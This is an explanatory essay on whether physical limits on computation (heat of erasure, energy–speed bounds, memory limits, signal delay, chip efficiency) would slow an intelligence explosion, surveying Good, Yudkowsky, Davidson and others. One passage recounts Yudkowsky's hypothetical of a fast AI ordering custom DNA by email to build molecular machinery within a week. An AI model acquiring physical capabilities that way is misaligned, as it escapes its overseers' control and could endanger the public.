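# Physical limits on computation and the speed of an intelligence explosion

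## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would a physical limit on it be?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress becomes very fast. The idea is more than sixty years old. Computers draw power, give off heat and send signals no faster than light, so the laws of nature limit what a computer of a given size and power supply can do. Today's computers work far below that limit. Some writers infer from this gap that AI could improve enormously and quickly, while others think the existence of a limit means no explosion can happen. Both conclusions depend on what would grow and which feature of that growth a limit would restrict.

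### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a more gradual route that already included better hardware. Engineers would start with a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. With a much larger budget, they could build the equivalent of a human baby, and with slightly more money, a baby Newton. After educating this machine and explaining to it how it was built,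 they would have it design a "far more economical and larger machine".

The argument assumes that the gains do not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit, as Yampolskiy recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015): a rise in intelligence must bring a proportionate rise in the ability to design the next generation. Otherwise, a system could improve itself forever and still gain little. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives an example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each generation adds only half of what the previous one added, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

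Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Yampolskiy uses the term more strictly, for a system that gets better at getting better, which excludes a program that merely buys more memory. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broader sense is more useful because it leaves open whether the loop produces an explosion. It also covers things AI systems have already done, such as finding more efficient ways to multiply matrices and helping to write the code of new AI systems.

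There is no agreed threshold for how fast "very fast" is. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, had in mind a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, and counted it as an explosion even if it took a century. Their usage depends mainly on the size of the rise, while most later authors care about its speed, and a limit can affect one without affecting the other. Neither usage requires anything to become infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the word "singularity" for an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time, which he thinks the laws of physics probably rule out.

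### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides recursive self-improvement into three loops by which part of AI development the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of an AI company's researchers. They devise better training algorithms, produce better data and find ways to improve a model's performance after training. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though some improvements to an existing model take much less time.

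In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The same factories then make more powerful chips, which run more and better AI researchers. A new design can go into production within weeks. Making as many chips as the world already has takes far longer, roughly a year judging by Nvidia's recent sales growth.

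In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories that make more chips. The extra chips train better AI systems, which design better robots. This loop starts out slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip research next and factory work last. They think an explosion could come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or only once all three loops are running.

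A single quantity, effective compute, lets one compare the loops. It is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

effective compute = number of chips × computation per chip × software efficiency

Each loop raises one of the three factors. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles although no chip has changed. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with computation growing roughly fourfold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. They also note that a thousandfold rise has recently come with a jump in capability as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. This pattern comes from a few generations of models and might not hold over many more.

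Effective compute is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. Ord points out that a system with unlimited effective compute might still do badly in fields where no algorithm can grade its answers, because much recent progress came from training on tasks with checkable results. Physics constrains the three factors unequally. Energy, heat and matter directly limit the number of chips and what each chip can do. Software efficiency is also limited, but by the minimum computation a task requires, and thermodynamics has no formula for that minimum.

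### What a limit could restrict

A physical limit could apply to the level AI finally reaches, the rate of growth, the time one cycle of improvement takes, or how long the fast period lasts.

A limit on the level is a ceiling, and Ord lists several possible sources of one. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips or neural networks may reach a limit far below what some other design could achieve, and training data may lack information that a system needs. Only some of these are physical limits in the strict sense, meaning that the laws of nature impose them on any machine.

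A cap on the growth rate limits how fast progress can happen, but not how far it can go. If effective compute can grow at most tenfold a year, for example, progress can continue at that pace until it reaches some other limit.

The time for one cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, is easy to confuse with the growth rate. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in 1942. Each neutron gave rise on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of neutrons emerge some seconds late, which stretched the average cycle to about a tenth of a second, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same gain per cycle but no late neutrons, the cycles would have been shorter and the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

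The gain per cycle matters as much as the time each cycle takes. If each AI system takes three months to produce a successor 10% better than itself, the systems improve by 46% in a year. If each successor is ten times better, they improve by a factor of 10,000. So a minimum cycle time caps the growth rate only if there is also a limit on the gain per cycle.

Duration depends on the other quantities, as it does for a car journey. If a road is 600 kilometres long, its length fixes where the car must stop, but the journey could take six hours or six minutes. If a car has a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and the road's length is unknown, nobody can tell from the top speed how far the car will go. We need both the length and the top speed to work out that the journey takes at least six hours.

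The natural unit for measuring how far computing is from a ceiling is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A ceiling a million times above the present level is six orders of magnitude away. If growth cannot exceed one order of magnitude a year, reaching the ceiling takes at least six years. Growth at that maximum rate also cannot last longer than six years, because it would then have reached the ceiling. Other limits can restrict how long fast growth lasts. For example, if investors withdraw after two years, the fast period may end then, even if computing has not reached the ceiling.

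### The headroom argument and its opposite

Headroom is the factor between present performance and a stated limit. Several authors move from large headroom to fast progress, usually without setting out all the steps. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics permit far more computation than present machines perform.
2. It is possible to build hardware that performs much of that computation.
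3. AI systems can design and build such hardware quickly.
4. More computation yields more capable AI.
5. So AI progress could be very fast.

The best-known statement of the first premise is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, dissipates around 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release at room temperature, is 0.003 attojoules. Yudkowsky concludes that it is physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one without shrinking it, cooling it or using any exotic form of computing. Such a mind would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds.

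*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a recent page from If Anyone Builds It, reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of existing components. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

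These figures measure the speed of thought, not its quality, and they do not establish that anyone can build the machine. Loosemore considers the second premise safe for modest gains, arguing that physical limits alone are very unlikely to stop a rise to 1,000 times the human level. Hutter agrees that computers are very far from the limits but says engineering difficulties may halt the process well before it approaches them. For the third premise, Yudkowsky describes a fast mind that orders custom DNA from laboratories by email, uses the resulting proteins to assemble a primitive molecular machine, and has working molecular manufacturing within about a week. He offers this only as an imaginable path. He is even more cautious about the fourth premise and doubts that a thousand times the hardware would produce anything close to a thousand times the intelligence.

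Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same physics. They argue that no intelligence explosion can occur because every computer needs matter and energy, both are finite, and growth that feeds on itself must therefore stop. Yampolskiy lists the ultimate limits of computation first among the arguments against recursive self-improvement, but grants that we are "obviously far away" from running out of matter for our computers. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* similarly criticizes current thinking about superintelligence for leaving out the physical reality of computation.

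### Four grades of feasibility

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "possible", which covers at least four different claims about a machine:

- Physics permits it, in that no law of nature rules it out.
- Some sequence of inventions leads to it. Each step has to be achievable with the tools that the earlier steps provide, even if nobody yet knows what the steps are.
- Engineers could build it with known methods, given enough time and money.
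- Someone could deliver it by a given date at a bearable cost.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. A factory that takes three years to build fails the last test for next year, even if engineers understand its design completely. Yudkowsky's million-fold brain passes the first test, and he claims only that. The headroom argument's conclusion is about dates, so it holds only if the machines pass the last test.

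The choice of grade can change the headroom by several orders of magnitude. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold with the current way of making chips, and about a millionfold if it approached the Landauer limit. A physical limit belongs to the first grade, and a practical limit, which depends on what people can design, manufacture, power and pay for by a given date, belongs to the last. Forecasting models often use an effective limit instead, which is the level at which software or hardware stops improving in the model. Its grade depends on how the modeller chose it.

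## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

The laws of physics limit computers in several ways. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it erases information. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can change state, given the energy it contains, and relativity limits how fast signals can travel between its parts. Some of these limits apply to every computer, while others apply only to computers that work in a certain way. Estimates of how much computers can still improve can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on which limit an author uses.

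### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state and an entropy of zero. But the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference between a former 0 and a former 1 must survive somewhere. It usually survives in the random motion of nearby molecules, whose entropy rises by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that amounts to heat of at least kT ln 2.

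At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and a machine that draws one kilowatt can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is a hundredth as large. Cooling a computer to that temperature on Earth would not save energy overall, because the refrigerator would use at least as much as the computer saved.

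The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. Not every logical operation has to dissipate kT ln 2, although the mathematician John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every one must (Lloyd, 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be recovered from the output and no information is lost. AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so a circuit that keeps only the output has lost information. The number of bits a multiplication erases depends on the circuit, so there is no fixed conversion from erasures to FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part).

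Nobody managed to test the limit directly for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), using a one-bit memory made from a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser beam that switched rapidly between two points created two neighbouring wells that could trap the bead. The left well represented 0 and the right well represented 1. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, applied a slowly increasing force towards the right, and raised the barrier again. The bead was meant to end up on the right wherever it had started. They calculated the heat released from the force and the bead's filmed movements, averaging over more than 600 cycles.

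As the cycles got longer, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2, and the excess over this limit shrank in inverse proportion to the duration. The limit holds only on average. Water molecules jostle the bead at random, so some individual cycles released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat.

One weakness is that the bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95% of the time, and a reset that sometimes fails does not erase a full bit. By the researchers' formula, a 90% success rate would lower the minimum to about 0.37kT, roughly half of kT ln 2. A talk abstract from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a cleaner comparison, in which a feedback system steered a charged particle with an electric field. When the procedure always erased the bit, the work needed in long cycles was consistent with kT ln 2. When it erased nothing, the work tended to zero. This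 links the work to erasing the bit rather than to moving the particle.

Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, found that erasing a bit can take less than kT ln 2 of work if the two wells have different shapes. This is consistent with the underlying rule that the surroundings must make up for whatever entropy the memory loses, because a particle that ends up in a roomier well loses less entropy. The entropy also doesn't have to be released as heat. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, review a proposal to erase a memory without using energy by drawing on the angular momentum of a set of spinning particles, whose entropy rises instead.

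The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's argument assumes the second law of thermodynamics, so it cannot be used to defend that law. The objection matters for the foundations of physics but hardly weakens the limit for engineers, who cannot violate the second law. David Reeb and Michael Wolf later derived the limit without assuming the second law, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount. Their derivation needs only a few conditions, chiefly that the surroundings start at a definite temperature and share no information with the memory.

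### Energy and speed

A different limit applies even to a computer that gives off no heat. To carry out an operation, a computer must change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Physicists call such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system's energy limits how fast it can make this change.

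A quantum state is a combination of components that each have a definite energy, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to that energy. The state becomes orthogonal to the one it started from only once the components have drifted far enough out of step. With less energy, they oscillate more slowly and the drift takes longer. To make this exact, let pₙ be the weight of the component with energy Eₙ. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

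S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have. For orthogonal states, both the real and the imaginary part of S are zero, which leaves t ≥ h/4E. So a system can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, which is the same as 2E/πħ.

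Only a system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this rate. One that runs through a long sequence of different states, as a useful computer does, is limited to half that rate. Margolus and Levitin conclude that adding a joule to a computer can never speed it up by more than about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. This limit concerns the energy a computer contains, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the energy it gives off. A computer could in principle use the same energy repeatedly.

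The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure in 1962. He divided the energy of a mass at rest, mc², by Planck's constant, which gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ state changes a second for each kilogram, a quarter of the rate that Lloyd later used. Landauer objected to going straight from E = h/t to a limit on computers, a calculation anyone could write on a napkin: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Lloyd reports criticisms that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, ignored the fact that several states can share the same energy, and neglected nonlinear effects in communication. The uncertainty relation means that a state with a small spread of energies changes slowly, not that measuring an energy precisely takes a long time, as many physicists once thought. Even when read correctly, it sets no limit for a given average energy, because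 the spread can be as large as one likes. Margolus and Levitin derived a limit that depends on the average energy.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change this total, because each processor then runs proportionally slower. Lloyd used the rate for switching between two states. A computer passing through a long sequence of different states would be limited to half as many operations, or 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ a second.

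Entropy sets the limit on memory. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so its capacity is largest when its energy can be arranged in the most ways. Lloyd estimated this limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer by treating all its mass as radiation filling that volume. The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd compares matter in this state to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang", and does not propose building it. Someone would have to turn the entire kilogram into energy, keep it inside a litre and control every particle exactly. Errors would still occur, and the computer would have to expel them as heat. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, about the total output of the Sun. Lloyd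 takes this as a reason to run well below the maximum speed.

Matter that stays solid allows much less. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and Lloyd supposes that each could store one bit and change it 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The strength of chemical bonds limits the rate per bit. An operation that takes 10⁻¹⁵ seconds involves around 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) explains that a molecular computer that switched any faster would start to break apart. Reading such a memory through a single channel would also be slow. At 10¹² bits a second, reading 10²³ bits once would take thousands of years.

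So a kilogram of matter has ten orders of magnitude less headroom if the computer must remain solid. The limit of 10⁵⁰ also assumes that all the energy takes part in the computation, but in an ordinary computer nearly all of it is locked up in the mass of the atoms. Lloyd points out that small quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy they use, but they are slow because that energy is tiny.

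### Does energy really limit speed?

Lloyd's calculation assumes that each operation must take the computer to an orthogonal state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) accepts Margolus and Levitin's theorem but shows that Lloyd's assumption is wrong.

Jordan's construction adds a clock to a quantum computer to record how many operations the computer has carried out. The clock's state is a wave spread over many readings at once, and as the wave moves forward, the computer carries out the corresponding operations. If the program has a million operations, the wave is about a million readings wide. Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program so that the wave starts entirely before the first operation and ends almost entirely after the last. In one worked example, measuring at the end gives the finished result with a probability of at least 88%.

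The wave is so wide that after each small movement it still overlaps heavily with its previous position. It therefore passes through only about three orthogonal states during the whole program, however many operations the program has. The entire computation takes about the minimum time the theorem allows for flipping a single bit at that energy. The operations stay in order, even though the timing of each is very uncertain, because the timings vary together.

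This does not make unlimited speed possible. In Jordan's basic version, the number of operations per unit of energy grows with the length of the program, but only because the energy falls. Making the computer itself ever faster at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between its parts. Nobody knew whether a computer could exceed every speed limit with both its energy and these forces bounded, or whether the scheme could work despite noise and imperfect parts. Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, and concludes that a real limit needs further assumptions about how densely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals travel between them.

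Such assumptions are easy to supply for ordinary matter. Sandberg calculates that neighbouring atoms in diamond need at least 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to exchange a signal. If each atom in a kilogram of diamond holds one bit and must receive a signal from a neighbour before every operation, the diamond can perform at most about 4 × 10⁴³ operations a second, however much energy is available. Jordan's objection therefore barely affects the estimates for solid matter, since the chemical limit is stricter still. It does weaken Lloyd's larger figure, which rests on energy alone. Physicists still use the formula for computers that apply operations one after another. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), for instance, counts the energy of the interactions that carry out each operation.

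### The limit on stored information

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory that holds for any kind of matter. A region with a finite size and a finite energy offers only a limited range of positions and momenta. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from dividing that range into arbitrarily small cells, so the number of distinguishable states is finite. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the result as

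I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where I is the number of bits, R is the radius of the region and c is the speed of light. This works out at 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A hydrogen atom could hold no more than about four million bits.

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, eleven orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's estimate for the same kilogram. The limit is this high because it assumes nothing about what the region contains. Only a black hole is known to reach it. Compressed into a black hole, a kilogram would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and could store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, far fewer than it could as a litre of radiation. The properties of atoms would limit a real memory long before Bekenstein's limit did.

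### Why large computers are slow to coordinate

Under the limits described so far, a computer could grow without losing speed, since twice the matter allows twice the operations. But signal delay and the need to remove heat mean that a computer does lose speed as it grows.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Sandberg (1999) measures this delay by the number of steps a component completes while a signal crosses the machine. In the human brain, that number is about one, because neurons are slow and the brain is small. A mind that reacts in a tenth of a second, as ours does, could be spread over 30,000 kilometres before the speed of light slowed it down. If it thought a million times faster, like the brain Yudkowsky imagined, it would have to fit within 30 metres.

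Heat favours the opposite design, because a computer produces heat throughout its volume but can only lose it through its surface. Suppose a sphere cools itself by radiation alone and can withstand 1,000 kelvin, at which each square metre radiates about 57 kilowatts. The largest sphere that can radiate heat as fast as it produces it has a radius of 170 kilometres divided by the number of watts produced per cubic metre. At one kilowatt per litre, or a million watts per cubic metre, that radius is 17 centimetres.

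Pumped coolant can carry away more heat than radiation, and fins add surface area. But *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) points out that heat leaving the fins must still pass through an imaginary smooth surface wrapped around the whole machine. If each square metre of that surface can carry only so much heat, the machine's power can grow only with the surface's area.

The 17-centimetre sphere uses about 21 kilowatts. To do a million times as much computing in the same way, a computer must radiate a million times as much heat, so it needs a million times the surface and 1,000 times the radius. Without the need to shed heat, it would need only a million times the volume, which is 100 times the radius. Cooling therefore makes signals take ten times as long to cross the computer.

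The table gives the delay for machines of different sizes whose parts switch once every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). Zeus and Uranos are two of Sandberg's imagined computers. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the size at which diamond would collapse under its own weight. Uranos is a swarm of machines around the Sun, at the same distance as the Earth.

| Computer | Distance a signal travels | Delay | Steps completed meanwhile |
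|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 cm | 33 picoseconds | 33 |
| Sphere using 21 kilowatts | 34 cm | 1.1 nanoseconds | 1,100 |
| Sphere using 21 gigawatts | 340 m | 1.1 microseconds | 1.1 million |
| Zeus | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 200 million km | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

If time were scaled so that one step in Zeus took a second, a message from a distant part would take more than a thousand years to arrive. Small computers can also have long delays relative to their speed. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could flip about 10¹⁰ times while light crossed the machine.

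How much the delay matters depends on the task. A computer with enough processors can add up a long list of numbers quickly by summing pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on. Predicting how three bodies will move under each other's gravity has to be done in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. Zeus could work on an enormous number of separate problems at once, but a single chain of reasoning that used all of Zeus's parts at every step would advance only about 25 steps a second.

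### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erases anything is not subject to the Landauer limit. Landauer thought such a computer would be useless, because its memory would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer runs a program while saving every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. This undoes each step and leaves the memory as it was at the start, apart from the answer.

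The circuits need operations that can run in both directions. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes on the first two inputs unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. The gate therefore computes AND without losing information, but the circuit has to carry two extra bits.

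Running the program forwards and backwards roughly doubles the time. Saving every step would take a vast amount of memory, but the computer can save only some steps and recompute the rest. Sandberg reports that a program with T steps can run reversibly in a time proportional to T if the memory grows by a factor of about Tᵃ, where a can be as small as one likes. If a program has a trillion steps and a is 0.1, it needs around 16 times the memory, ignoring constant factors. A smaller a saves memory but requires more recomputing.

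In theory, such a computer could run without any power. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed one in which perfectly elastic billiard balls carry out the logic by colliding on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that even if its parts were perfect, the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomize the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors means mapping many wrong states onto one right state. This is a form of erasure, so the Landauer limit applies again.

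A computer can still reduce its heat by running more slowly. Earley analyses machines in which the heat from each operation falls in proportion to the speed, so a component running at half speed gives off half as much heat per operation and a quarter as much per second. A computer 100 times wider has a million times as many components but only 10,000 times the surface, so each component can give off only a hundredth of the heat per second, which it does by running at a tenth of the speed. The larger computer therefore performs 100,000 times as many operations per second, while one that erased information at every step would manage only 10,000 times as many. In general, the rate grows with the radius to the power of 2.5 instead of 2, and Earley proves that no computer above absolute zero can do better until it is so large that its own gravity matters.

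The advantage requires more parts, each of them slower. This suits problems a computer can divide up, but long chains of dependent steps take even longer. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less heat than ordinary ones, but we can't predict from the theory when a whole computer could work this way.

A reversible computer cannot undo the data its sensors collect, because the outside world that produced them has since changed. It must also, therefore, either store these data forever or spend energy erasing them. Sandberg has Zeus run at 4 kelvin, where it can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as several large power stations produce. That is enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second, while its components could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. At full speed, Zeus could erase only about one bit for every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

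## How far below those limits are today's chips and the human brain?

A data centre has a limited supply of power, so how much it can compute depends on how many operations its chips perform per joule. We can measure this number (FLOP/J) for today's chips, estimate it for the human brain, and calculate a maximum from the Landauer limit. The maximum depends on assumptions about how a machine does arithmetic, and can vary by more than four orders of magnitude depending on which assumptions we choose.

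### What chips achieve now

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the efficiency of AI chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J. It does not specify how many bits the chips use to store each number. This matters because multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes much less energy, though it is less precise. AI companies now use formats with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, known as FP16, FP8 and FP4.

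Rubin is Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2026. The operation rates below come from Nvidia's published specifications. The efficiencies are based on an assumed power draw of 2,300 watts, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

| Format | Operations per second | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| FP8 | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10¹² |
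| FP16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹² |

These are peak rates, which real programs rarely reach. Nvidia also advertises 5 × 10¹⁶ FP4 operations a second, but that figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia's figures give 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J in FP4, almost the same as for the chip alone. So 10¹³ FLOP/J is still a fair round number for FP4 and FP8.

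Progress looks slower if the number format stays the same. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16 for Nvidia's older H100 chip and 2.1 × 10¹² for Meta's MTIA. In FP16, Rubin is only about a quarter more efficient than the H100, and less efficient than the MTIA. This may understate the progress, because Rubin does FP8 operations more than four times as fast as FP16 ones, which suggests that Nvidia devoted little of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic. Still, much of the elevenfold efficiency gain from the H100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4 comes from less precise arithmetic. Chip designers cannot repeat that gain many times, since a number needs at least one bit.

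### How far present transistor technology can go

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology in which electric charge on transistors and wires represents the bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They considered the energy a chip loses by switching transistors, by charging the wires between them, and through leakage in transistors that are not switching.

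The loss from transistors is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues assumed that a switch would take at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. They estimated the number of switches from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. A real chip also needs circuits to control the calculation, so they allowed for up to 3,000 switches.

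The H100, for example, has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that third would be ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Charging and discharging a wire loses energy equal to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and Ho and colleagues allowed for at most a tenfold reduction. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, so the researchers assumed an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today.

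Lowering the voltage helps most, because the loss is proportional to its square. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the loss by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the current through it would then differ only about fourfold between on and off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings, so they took 0.1 volts as the minimum.

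Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final calculation. In most of the cases they considered, it was at most a thousandth of the other losses. In the early 2000s, the chip industry expected leakage to become the largest loss, but manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin, which leaks far less.

None of these quantities is known precisely, so they repeatedly drew a random value for each from its range and calculated the resulting FLOP/J. They treated each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely and varied how strongly the quantities depended on one another. The results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J in FP4, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires each lose about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

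Ho and colleagues divided this limit by 16 to compare it with the H100's FP16 rate, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. That left room for a 207-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Chips have used up little of this headroom since. By the same method, Rubin could still improve about 170-fold in FP16 and 310-fold in FP4. The two figures differ because Rubin performs only about nine times as many operations in FP4 as in FP16, rather than the 16 times predicted by the squared rule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page updated in 2026, still estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

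The estimate applies only to conventional chips. It excludes chips that recover the energy stored in their transistors, send signals as light, or process data inside the memory itself, any of which might do better. But it is generous to conventional chips, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules (80 × 10⁻¹² joules), about 500 times as much as an operation on it. A chip therefore comes close to its peak efficiency only if it uses each number it fetches hundreds of times.

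### From erased bits to arithmetic

Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much more efficient chips could become by converting the Landauer limit into FLOP/J. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so 16 bits go in and 8 come out, and a machine that does not keep the inputs must erase at least 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps. At room temperature, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's 10¹³.

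The weak point is the allowance for intermediate steps. An 8-bit multiplier built on the same plan as Ho and colleagues' 4-bit circuit would contain about 320 simple logic gates. Each gate produces an intermediate result, which an ordinary chip overwrites in the next calculation. A chip must also add the product to a running total, handle exponents and move numbers in and out of temporary storage. About 1,000 erasures per operation is therefore more realistic, which lowers the limit to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J and the headroom to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

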